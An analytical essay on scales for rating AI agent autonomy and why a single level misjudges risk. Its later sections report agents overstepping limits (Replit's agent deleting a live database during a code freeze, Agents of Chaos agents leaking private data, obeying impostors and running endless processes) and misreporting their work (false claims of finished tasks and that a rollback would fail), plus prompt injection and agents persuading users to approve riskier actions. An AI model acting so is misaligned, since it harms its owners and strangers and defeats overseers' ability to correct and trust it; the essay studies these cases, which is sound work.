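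From GC.1 to GC.4, the goal complexity levels describe how well an agent can plan, from pursuing one goal directly to balancing many difficult subgoals. At GC.5 the agent can also generate its own goals and interpret underspecified objectives, which is different from planning well. The scale therefore has no level for an agent that may choose its own goals but can pursue only very simple ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete, measured against human effort. That would be close to METR's time horizon, which measures capability but not who chose the goal.

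The choice of axes can also determine whether two agents can be ranked. On a plain reading of these definitions, the invoice checker is at A.1, E.2 and GC.1, because it does one simple task and people act on its flags. The research agent is more general, and is at A.5 and GC.5 during its day of work. If it fully controls its sandbox, it also reaches E.3 and so ranks above the invoice checker on every axis. The two agents were incomparable on the five properties used earlier, because the invoice checker runs for longer and has nobody on call. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has no separate axis for either fact.

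### Reading autonomy from source code

An assessor can also look at how developers built an agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspect orchestration code, the software that passes information between models, tools and users. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored ten applications on five attributes without combining the scores. They group two of the attributes, actions and environment, under impact and the other three under oversight.

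| Attribute | Least autonomy | Middle | Most autonomy | Rater agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs arbitrary code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Internet and host machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit | 0.67 |
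| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

The last column shows how well three raters agreed. It uses Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C),

where P is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and C is the agreement to expect from guessing. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Over all five attributes it was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial.

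The low figure for actions is surprising, since whether an agent can run arbitrary code seems like a plain fact. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks, which makes the code harder to judge. Kappa may also exaggerate the disagreement, because most applications received the same score for actions. In the final consensus, eight of the ten had the highest score and two had the middle one. If the raters' individual scores were split the same way, two raters would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to about 78% actual agreement. The same calculation for human involvement gives about 84%, so the raters may have agreed almost as often on actions as on human involvement.

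We can test how often real agents can be ranked by comparing the consensus profiles of these ten applications in pairs. One application dominates the other in 18 of the 45 pairs, two pairs are identical, and 25 are incomparable. If we leave out observability, only 11 pairs are incomparable. Whether most of these pairs can be ranked therefore depends on whether an agent becomes more autonomous when nobody keeps logs. Observability is also one of the attributes on which the raters agreed least. The sample is tiny and comes from a single framework, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

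Code inspection can miss how an agent behaves in use. Even when an AutoGen developer chooses the setting that always asks for human input, the agent can continue after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic reply. An application may also have one agent that consults the user while others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team and GraphRAG as each having one agent that consults the user, yet they give Dream Team the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. The scores may differ because a person can be either a fallback or the main source of input, but the table of scores doesn't show this.

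Inspection avoids the need to run a possibly dangerous agent. It can also reveal choices that a product description might omit. Composio's developers, for example, consistently overrode AutoGen's default and ran code outside the protective container. Cihon and colleagues expect the method to be cheap enough to use on many agents, but they report no costs. They leave goal-setting and fallback for future work because these may depend on the model or on how people deploy the agent.

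### What assisted evaluation measures

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation that sets an agent's autonomy level by the least user involvement it needs to reach a pass mark. This level can therefore depend on the agent's ability, although they define autonomy by how developers designed the agent to operate.

Suppose testers try three versions of the database assistant on merging duplicate patient records, with a pass mark of 90%. The locked version can't run any command until somebody approves it. The other two may act alone, and one of them asks about doubtful cases but continues if nobody answers. The success rates are invented:

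| Version | No user | A script approves every request | A person approves or rejects each request | Level from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, strong model | 0% | 95% | 97% | 4 |
| Free to act, weak model | 70% | 70% | 93% | 4 |
| Free to act, strong model that asks when in doubt | 94% | 94% | 97% | 5 |

The locked version and the weak version both end up at level 4, the locked one because it needs permission and the weak one because it needs somebody to catch its mistakes. Judged by its design, however, the locked version belongs at level 1 if its user plans the work, because it must ask before every command. The third version gets level 5 because it can manage alone, even if it consults its user all day in practice.

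The level also depends on the pass mark. If the testers raise it to 96%, the third version drops to level 4, even though the agent hasn't changed. A better model could lift the weak version to level 5 without any change to its rules for asking. Assisted evaluation therefore measures capability under the restrictions the developers have built in. This is useful to an operator who wants to know how little help an agent needs, but it doesn't measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it.

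Testers could fix much of this by adding the run in which a script approves everything, using a copy of the database. An agent that passes with the script was only waiting for permission, while one that passes only with a careful person needed that person's judgement. Testers would still have to read the agent's design or watch ordinary use to learn how often it asks unnecessarily.

Feng and colleagues present their evaluation as an early idea. They also propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves. A certificate based on this evaluation would need renewing whenever the developer changed the model.

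### Two scales instead of one

Two proposals from 2026 keep numbered levels but use two scales at once. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by engineers at ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the organisation lets it do from A1 to A5. *Separating Capability from Permission* ties several facts to each level of allowed autonomy:

| Level | What people do | Scope of the agent's work |
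|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out the work, calling on the agent for each task | A single local task |
| A2 | Give instructions and act on the agent's advice | Decision support |
| A3 | Supervise | A workflow |
| A4 | Set goals and constraints | A system |
| A5 | Set policies | The organisation |

The invoice checker doesn't fit this table. Its task is as narrow as any at A1, but an A1 agent runs only when a person calls it, and nobody calls or supervises the invoice checker. The scheme separates capability from permission, but it still ties supervision to scope.

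The capability rating also limits the permitted level, so an agent at C3 can have A3 at most. This rules out ten of the 25 possible pairs. The engineers say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which fairly describes the invoice checker. But if the checker is rated C1, their table limits it to A1, so it may not run unprompted.

Within the limit, risk advisers use the company's existing questionnaire to decide which level is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent goes back for redesign. ExxonMobil has applied the scheme to two systems:

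- A data-repair system finds gaps in drilling data and starts jobs to fill them. It is at C4 but may operate only at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data.
- An engineering assistant helps people who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only advise, at A2, because mistakes in the field are often impossible to undo.

Each component of the data-repair system is at C3, but the combined system reaches C4, so an assessor who looked at the components separately would set the limit too low. The two cases show that a company can use the scheme to hold an agent below its technical limit, but not that different reviewers would choose the same levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* names agreement between reviewers as a design goal and leaves testing it for later.

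Safin and Balta pair Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels with five levels of agency. The lowest agency level is a model with no tools, and the next four add safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to undo, and changes that are hard to undo. This scale combines reach with reversibility. It places an agent that reads confidential files below one that edits a draft, even though a leak of those files can't be undone.

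Assessors can also disagree about reversibility. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public office's agent classifies incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Safin and Balta put sending the email at level 4, among the changes that are easy to undo, and note that the recipients can correct mistakes. Another assessor could reasonably choose level 5 because nobody can unsend an email.

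In the same office, the autonomy of one system can vary from case to case. When the agent's classifier is confident, the agent sends the document at autonomy level 5. When confidence falls below a threshold, an expert reviews the document first, and the level drops to 4. A profile for the whole system would have to give both levels and how often each applies.

Safin and Balta chart agency against autonomy and draw curves through combinations that they consider equally workable. A powerful agent under close human direction can be as workable as an unsupervised agent that only reads. The database assistant resembles the first kind, which they call a "supertool". The unattended purchasing agent is near the corner with high agency and high autonomy, which they regard as the hardest to deploy. No formula defines the curves, and Safin and Balta say the curves need testing on real deployments.

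Most of these schemes separate autonomy from related properties more than they divide autonomy itself. They put capability, reach or task difficulty on one axis, and approvals, check-ins and fallback together on another. Lassiter and Bent similarly make autonomy one of five dimensions of "agenticness", alongside learning, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with the environment and consistency over time. This separation is enough to distinguish the database assistant from the invoice checker, but not an agent that reports to a clerk who can't cancel orders from one that never reports but has a buyer on call.

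### From a profile to a decision

Somebody who has to approve or reject an agent needs a rule as well as a profile, such as a limit on each axis. Huang and colleagues compare a vehicle's three scores with the minimums its mission requires, and they expect the risk to grow with a shortfall on any axis. A firm that wants to restrain its agents would set maximums instead. With the scores from the previous section and a maximum of 2 on every property, only the purchasing agent passes. The invoice checker fails because it runs for a long time with nobody on call, even though it can only flag invoices.

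A firm can avoid this by forbidding certain combinations of scores instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for this kind of restriction when they call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. In the five-property table, a firm could reject any agent that scores at least 2 on scope, at least 2 on permissions and 3 on fallback. This rule would exclude only 64 of the 1,024 possible profiles. Of the five example agents, it would reject only the unattended purchasing agent.

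Meta proposed a simpler rule of this type in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. In a session, an agent may have any two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not run without human approval or some other reliable check. The rule mainly protects against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

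Only one of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three questions calls for supervision, so the other seven need no ranking. If the unattended purchasing agent reads suppliers' web pages, it has all three properties and no supervisor. It then breaks the rule unless something else, such as a payment system that enforces the list and the limit, counts as a reliable check. The database assistant could also have all three properties, but a person approves every command.

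Yes-or-no questions still need interpretation. The invoice checker reads documents from outsiders and has access to the firm's private orders, so how the rule applies depends on whether writing a flag counts as changing something. The rule also does not cover every danger, since an agent with only two of the properties can still order 400 chairs instead of 40 by mistake.

Two forbidden combinations can already be more than a weighted sum can express. Suppose a firm forbids wide scope together with no means of recovery, and also forbids self-chosen goals together with long unattended runs. It allows wide scope with self-chosen goals, and it allows long unattended runs with no means of recovery, as in the invoice checker. Let s, f, g and d be the points for wide scope, no fallback, self-chosen goals and long duration, and let t be the total at which the firm rejects an agent. Then

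s + f ≥ t and g + d ≥ t,

but also

s + g < t and f + d < t.

Adding the first pair gives a total of at least 2t for all four, and adding the second pair gives a total of less than 2t. No choice of points can satisfy both, so the firm can't turn its policy into a points system with a single cut-off, even though it can state the policy in two short sentences.

Comparison by dominance is better suited to changes to an agent the firm has already approved. If a new version is no higher on any property, the firm can let the old approval stand. Otherwise, a reviewer looks at the properties that have increased. If a purchasing agent gets a longer list of items but reports every half hour, the reviewer would need to check its permissions again, but nobody would have to decide whether it had become more autonomous overall.

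The work this saves depends on how similar the agents are. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications on five attributes. There are 90 ways to replace one of these applications with another, and only 22 of them raise none of the five scores, so a firm that switched between unrelated products would usually need a new review. Successive versions of the same agent probably differ less.

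## How a single rating misleads risk assessment

A reviewer who has to approve or reject an agent mainly wants to know how much harm it is likely to do. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

L = n × p × (1 − c) × h.

Here n is the number of actions the agent takes each day, p is the share of those actions that are errors, c is the share of errors that somebody catches in time, and h is the average harm from an error that nobody catches. L is the expected loss per day.

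Two more invented agents show how far this estimate can differ from an autonomy level. A labelling agent sorts customer emails into folders, and nobody checks its work. A treasury agent prepares large bank transfers, and a treasurer has to approve each one.

| | Labelling agent | Treasury agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day (n) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of errors (p) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of errors caught (c) | 0% | 90% |
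| Harm per uncaught error (h) | 1 euro | 1 million euros |
| Expected loss per day (L) | 1 euro | 2,000 euros |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the labelling agent is at level 5. The treasury agent is at level 1 if the treasurer also plans the transfers, or at level 4 if the agent plans them. Either way, its level is lower than the labelling agent's, but its expected loss is 2,000 times as high. To reduce that loss to one euro a day, the treasurer would have to catch all but one in 20,000 errors.

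The approvals are still worth having, because without them the treasury agent would lose 20,000 euros a day. If everything else about an agent stays fixed, less human involvement usually does mean a higher expected loss. But comparing the levels of two agents is a mistake when they also differ in other ways. We can infer something about c from an agent's level, and perhaps about n, because an agent that waits for approval gets less done. We can't infer anything about h, because it depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo the damage.

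A firm might not learn this from experience. The treasury agent makes an uncaught error about once every 500 days, so even if it works every day, it has a 48% chance of making none in its first year. The labelling agent makes about one error a day. A manager who compared their records after a year could easily conclude that the labelling agent was the dangerous one.

### What the estimate leaves out

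The errors that people catch may be the least expensive ones. Suppose the treasury agent makes ten errors, nine that would cost 1,000 euros each and one that would cost 1 million. A treasurer who catches only the nine smaller errors catches 90% of the errors but prevents less than 1% of the harm. The formula accounts for this only if the assessor calculates h from uncaught errors alone, and few firms will have enough of those to calculate an average.

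Errors can also come in clusters. If the labelling agent works perfectly for 999 days and then misfiles all 1,000 emails on one day, it still loses one euro a day on average. Clustering matters more when several errors close together do more harm than the same errors spread out. A company that could survive one wrong transfer might go bankrupt after ten in an afternoon. Several agents can also go wrong together, as in July 2026, when about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

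Deliberate misuse doesn't fit the formula well. An assessor measures p on ordinary work, where errors happen more or less by accident. An attacker looks for the request that makes the agent do the most damage, and can repeat it once it works. An agent that handles 99.9% of honest requests correctly might fail every time on that request.

The formula also leaves out human errors that an agent could prevent. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* gives the example of a guide dog that refuses to walk into traffic when its handler tells it to go forward, and argues that artificial agents should sometimes refuse unsafe instructions too. A treasury agent that refused to send a transfer with a mistyped amount would save money that isn't counted in L.

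For these reasons, the two daily losses are only rough estimates. But the assessor would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 for the labelling agent to be riskier.

### Equal levels, averages and new tools

Two agents at the same autonomy level can do very different amounts of harm. The invoice checker and the unattended purchasing agent are both at level 5. If each makes one uncaught error a week, the invoice checker wastes five minutes of a clerk's time, while the purchasing agent may order 360 unwanted chairs.

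Averaging scores for several properties can also hide the one that matters. Suppose an assessor scores volume, lack of review and harm per error from 0 to 3. The labelling agent gets 3, 3 and 0, for an average of 2. The treasury agent gets 1, 0 and 3, for an average of about 1.3. The averages wrongly rank the labelling agent as riskier because three points represent a millionfold difference in harm per error but only a tenfold difference in the share of uncaught errors.

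An average could rank the losses correctly if each point meant a tenfold increase, because adding points would then amount to multiplying the quantities. On such a scale, the treasury agent gets six more points than the labelling agent for harm, one fewer for review and about 1.7 fewer for volume. Its total is about 3.3 points higher, which corresponds to a loss 2,000 times as large. But to assign these points, the assessor has to estimate every quantity in the formula, and could just as well report the loss in euros.

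An agent's level can also stay the same when a new tool makes it riskier. Suppose a level 4 agent edits documents, and its developer gives it a tool that can change the customer database. The agent still plans its own work and asks the user only when it is stuck or when an action is on the user's list for approval, so it remains at level 4. But a mistake could now delete every customer record, whereas before it could at worst ruin a document.

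Feng and colleagues foresee part of this problem. The autonomy certificate they propose would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. They note that adding a database tool can invalidate the certificate, because it creates new situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. The developer would then have to reapply, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. The new certificate might well give the same level. A risk register that recorded only the level would then show no change, even though the full certificate would list the new tool.

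### Approvals that nobody reads

The treasury agent's level describes how its developers designed it to work with the treasurer. If the treasurer reads only half of the requests and approves the rest unread, the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 45%, and the expected loss rises from 2,000 to 11,000 euros a day. If the treasurer approves every request unread, the expected loss rises to 20,000 euros a day. The agent has the same level in all three cases because it asks before every transfer.

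Feng and colleagues list this kind of "rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4. They also worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention and gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions. A firm could test its treasurer's attention by blocking real payments for an hour, adding some deliberately wrong transfers to the queue and counting how many the treasurer rejects. That would give it an estimate of c, which it can't get from the agent's design.

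An approval may not prevent harm, even if somebody reads it. Some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as more dangerous if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as generating its own revenue. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can generate revenue alone and a level 4 agent that fails without help. A framework might class the level 5 agent as less safe, but if the level 4 agent needs only one simple approval from its user to start earning money, the two pose similar risks.

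Requiring the user to approve an agent's actions guards against the agent's mistakes but not against the user's own bad intentions. An honest user might refuse to approve a fraudulent sale, but a user who set up the agent to defraud people will approve it at once. Feng and colleagues conclude that assessors should study how far an agent gets with different amounts of help, instead of recording only whether it succeeds alone.

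### One agent with several jobs

Many agents do some jobs alone and ask for approval on others. The table below describes a hypothetical office agent that makes errors in 0.1% of its actions, whatever the job.

| Job | Actions per day | Errors caught | Harm per uncaught error | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | 500 | None | 10 euros | 5 euros |
| Paying invoices | 10 | 90%, by an approver | 5,000 euros | 5 euros |
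| Deleting old folders | 2 | None | 100,000 euros | 200 euros |

Deletions make up 0.4% of the agent's actions but 95% of its expected loss. The agent would probably be rated level 4 because it works alone except when it needs approval for a payment. An assessor who saw that rating might ask how carefully people approve the payments but not ask about the folders.

### Level 2 agents with unrestricted access

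*Agents of Chaos*, a study of six agents that worked in a laboratory's shared chat channels in early 2026, shows how misleading a low autonomy level can be. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

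Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, which kept it away from the researchers' personal computers. It could run any command on that machine, in some cases with administrator rights. It could also use its tools without restriction and rewrite its own operating instructions.

The researchers documented several kinds of harm:

- One agent gave somebody other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and another disclosed a Social Security number and bank details that the researchers had planted in a mailbox.
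- An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret. Its owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email containing the secret was still in the online mailbox.
- An agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted the files that stored its memory and handed over administrative access.
- Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days, and an agent started background programs that had no end point.
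- After the two weeks were over, an agent sent its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

In several cases, agents also reported that they had finished a task when they had not, which makes errors harder to catch.

*Agents of Chaos* does not estimate how often agents fail. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. They also describe five attempts that didn't go as planned, including one in which an agent repeatedly refused to forge the sender of an email. We therefore can't estimate p from the study, or tell whether agents at a higher level would have done better or worse.

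*Agents of Chaos* places its agents at level 2 of the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, which rates how far an agent can make decisions independently of a human teammate:

| Level | What the agent does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows a fixed program | A factory arm that carries on even if a part is missing |
| 1 | Supports actions that a person performs | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
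| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone continuously, though a person can override it | A warehouse robot inside a fenced site |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A system that runs a farm from planting to harvest |

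An agent with administrator rights and access to private email therefore gets the same level as a robot vacuum cleaner. The placement follows from the scale's definitions, but the researchers later add that the agents took actions appropriate to level 4 with a level 2 understanding. That description warns an owner of the danger much more clearly, but it requires two ratings.

An agent can also become safer by moving up a level on this scale. If an agent at level 2 learned to recognise when it needed help, it would move to level 3. It would then hand over some of the tasks it now gets wrong, so with the same tools its expected loss would fall. A company that tried to limit its risk by accepting only agents at level 2 or below would exclude the agents that recognise when they need help.

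*Agents of Chaos* describes its agents in enough detail to try rating them on Feng and colleagues' scale, though the paper doesn't do so itself. While setting up their tools, the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and owners often had to do part of the work. This fits level 1 or 2. When the agents handled email, they answered routine messages alone and referred suspicious ones to their owners, which is closer to level 4. None of them fits level 5, because their owners could still redirect them. One agent spent over an hour promising to leave a chat server, then agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it to.

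These agents rate well short of full autonomy on both scales, and neither rating reflects their unrestricted access. Feng and colleagues' scale has a further problem here because it defines the user as whoever made the original request, who in many of the harmful cases was not the owner. Before wiping its email setup, the agent asked the stranger for confirmation, and she gave it twice. By that definition, the agent involved its user closely and so acted with little autonomy, even though its owner, who lost the email setup, had no say.

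### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. This account comes mainly from Lemkin's social media posts. The agent attributed the deletion to panic, but a model's description of its own motives is poor evidence of what went wrong.

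Feng and colleagues placed Replit Agent at level 3 in a list describing products as of June 2025. During the freeze, the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything, which is closer to level 1. Lemkin could not have learned from either level that the agent could still reach the live database. His instruction had reduced the agent's permissions but left its action scope unchanged.

The harm from the deletion also depended on whether Lemkin could reverse it. The agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have been permanent. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes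 Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, reports permanent data loss, which conflicts with Fortune's account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three main changes: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent only plans. Before that, as SaaStr complained, users could not discuss ideas with the agent without putting live code at risk. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps using a development database after a customer publishes an app, so further changes in the editor do not directly modify live data.

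Of these three changes, only the planning mode affects the agent's autonomy level, and only while somebody is using it. Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach, and better rollbacks make its mistakes easier to undo, but neither changes how often the agent consults its user. Anyone who tracked Replit's safety by the agent's autonomy level would therefore have missed both improvements.

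### Whether published schemes use levels to measure risk

Defenders of autonomy levels can reply that nobody intended the levels as risk scores, so it is unsurprising that they measure risk poorly in these examples.

This is largely true of several schemes. Feng and colleagues, who keep the level separate from capability and environment, suggest using it to decide which parts of an agent to test. At levels 4 and 5, assessors would focus on long-term planning, and at levels 2 and 3 on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback. The ExxonMobil scheme uses risk to set the level instead of inferring risk from it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* uses its scale in arguing that agents may sometimes need more autonomy to keep people safe.

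But Feng and colleagues also draw conclusions about risk from the level itself. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work and say that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They also suggest that a developer could cite a level 3 certificate as evidence that an agent is safe in some high-stakes settings, because it will consult its user. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the user can spot the agent's errors. If the treasury agent consulted somebody who knew nothing about bank transfers, it would be at the same level, but the consultation would not make it safer.

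*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) links autonomy levels directly to risk. It states that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system" and calls for wide adoption of levels to help developers and users understand the risks. Its five levels depend on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, and at the third it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next, and at the fifth it writes and runs new code.

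Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by reviewing research and product descriptions and asking how a higher level of autonomy affects each of 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They found that the risk grows for nine of the values, including safety, security and privacy. The other five, including efficiency and equity, see both risks and benefits. These findings are reasoned judgements about what could go wrong, as they did not measure how much harm agents at each level have caused.

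Mitchell and colleagues' scale handles one of the earlier examples better than Feng and colleagues' does, because it puts the more dangerous agent higher. The invoice checker belongs at the second level because its model only chooses whether to raise a flag. The database assistant belongs at the fifth if the commands it writes count as new code, although their table has no entry for human approval. But the research agent is also at the fifth level if it writes and runs code in its closed sandbox, while a purchasing agent that spends a company's money through ready-made tools is no higher than the fourth.

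A single rating can mislead because it combines sources of risk that can change separately. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the growing danger of more autonomous agents to broader access to other systems, more sophisticated chains of action and less human oversight. An agent that gains all three will usually become riskier, but it can gain any one without the others. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. That danger comes from the connection and exists at any level where the agent can make a payment.

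Their main recommendation depends less on the scale as a whole. They argue only against building agents at the fifth level, for which they see no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. A person could accept that argument without believing every fourth-level agent is riskier than every third-level one. But a buyer who follows their advice to use levels to understand risk may well assume this, and choose a third-level agent with access to the payroll over a fourth-level agent that can only search a public library catalogue.

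## The case for keeping simple levels

Defenders of levels compare them with what people would use instead, which in most firms isn't a carefully completed profile. A buyer who chooses the payroll agent over the library agent has misread the levels, but without them the same buyer might have had only a sales demonstration to go by.

Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that most organisations deploying agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy. The estimate is based on conversations and industry surveys. One firm's "AI agent" may draft replies for a person to review, while another firm's changes live software without approval. A shared scale would give boards, regulators and insurers a common way to describe the difference.

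Rules also need cut-off points. People don't gain good judgement at exactly 18, but officials can apply a voting age of 18 in seconds. A firm could just as easily require a director's signature for every agent at level 4 or above. A rule against combinations of properties, such as wide access with nobody on call, also gives a yes or a no, but people first have to agree on what counts as wide access. They can disagree about level 4 too, but that is one boundary to argue about instead of several.

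A detailed profile helps only people who read it. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone picking the safer of two agents is right 50% of the time by guessing, 70% by going by the levels, and 90% by reading both profiles. If people read the profiles with probability q and otherwise guess, they are right with probability 0.5 + 0.4q, which is above 0.7 only if q is more than one half. For some pairs, such as the payroll and library agents, levels do worse than guessing. Even so, a firm that replaces levels with profiles should find out whether people read them.

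Some levels are also easy to check. If an agent must ask before every action, one unapproved action proves it has broken the rule, and a program that holds the credentials can prevent such actions. Reavis argues that levels mean little without this kind of enforcement. A program that limits how far an agent sets its own goals would be much harder to write.

Simple levels might help an insurer, who may have to compare hundreds of unfamiliar products, even though some airlines have abandoned them for pilots, who know their aircraft in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about several airlines that gave their pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. With experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. Their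 revised policies let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

### Measuring an agent and assigning duties

People can use "level 3" as a measure of how autonomous an agent is, or as a tier that sets out duties somebody must carry out. A measure is wrong if it ranks agents in an order they don't really have. A tier doesn't depend on that order being real, though its duties can be too strict or too lax for a particular agent.

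Laboratories that handle microbes already use tiers of this kind, called biosafety levels:

| Biosafety level | Typical microbe | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of E. coli | Hand-washing, no food or drink in the laboratory |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | Cultures of tuberculosis bacteria | Safety cabinets for all work with the microbe, air that flows inward |
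| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Biosafety levels have a clear order because each broadly keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. The microbes themselves don't have to fall on a single scale. Safety officers consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists and what the scientists plan to do, and then choose a set of precautions. Microbes also have a separate classification, the risk group, which can differ from the biosafety level. HIV is in risk group 3, for example, but laboratories can test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2.

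Even in a successful system of tiers, such as biosafety levels, people sometimes have to choose precautions individually instead of using a fixed set. A laboratory that grows HIV in small quantities for research may combine a level 2 building with level 3 working practices, because the virus doesn't spread through the air as tuberculosis does.

Reavis's proposal for agents is partly a system of tiers, because the level would determine who has to authorise an agent:

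| Level | What the agent may do | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inform people, who take all the actions | – |
| 1 | Carry out each action after a person approves it | The business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | A manager and the security team |
| 3 | Decide within set boundaries and refer other cases to a person | A review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies | Senior executives |
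| 5 | Set its own goals | Nobody, because Reavis considers it unsuitable for businesses today |

The invoice checker arguably belongs at level 0, because its flags only inform people, although Feng and colleagues' definitions put it at level 5. The unattended purchasing agent doesn't qualify for level 3, because it has nobody to refer cases to, or for level 4, because nobody watches it. A firm that followed the scheme would have to put somebody on call before deploying the agent. The scheme handles both agents well, even though its levels don't represent amounts of one quantity.

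It does less well with the database assistant, which has administrator credentials but would be at level 1. The business owner alone could authorise it, and Reavis suggests that a yearly review might be enough at that level. Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and proposes a second classification by what the agent can do. An agent that executes code might then need a sandbox and resource limits at any level. This second classification would identify the risk from the database assistant, but only because somebody had assessed its access separately from its autonomy.

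### Evidence that the degree of automation matters

The best evidence that a coarse ranking can predict something useful comes from experiments on people working with automated systems. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only diagnoses a fault and one that also recommends a repair. More automation generally helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

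| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Three degrees of automation make three pairs, so if ranking them by performance reverses one pair, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau doesn't depend on the size of the steps between degrees, so it suits an ordinal scale. Results differed a good deal between individual experiments, especially for workload.

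The effect seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weak evidence.

The researchers divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each experiment, they ranked one system as having a higher degree of automation than another if it automated later stages, or automated a stage more fully, with everything else equal. They wrote that they could not rank a system that heavily automated an early stage against one that lightly automated a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments contained such a pair. The results therefore support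 ranking versions of one system that differ in a single direction, but they don't help to rank the database assistant against the invoice checker.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect predicts much about complex work, because most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other people. With more automation, routine performance improved for airline pilots and got worse for one group of military personnel. It was unrelated to automation for a second military group and for air traffic controllers. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

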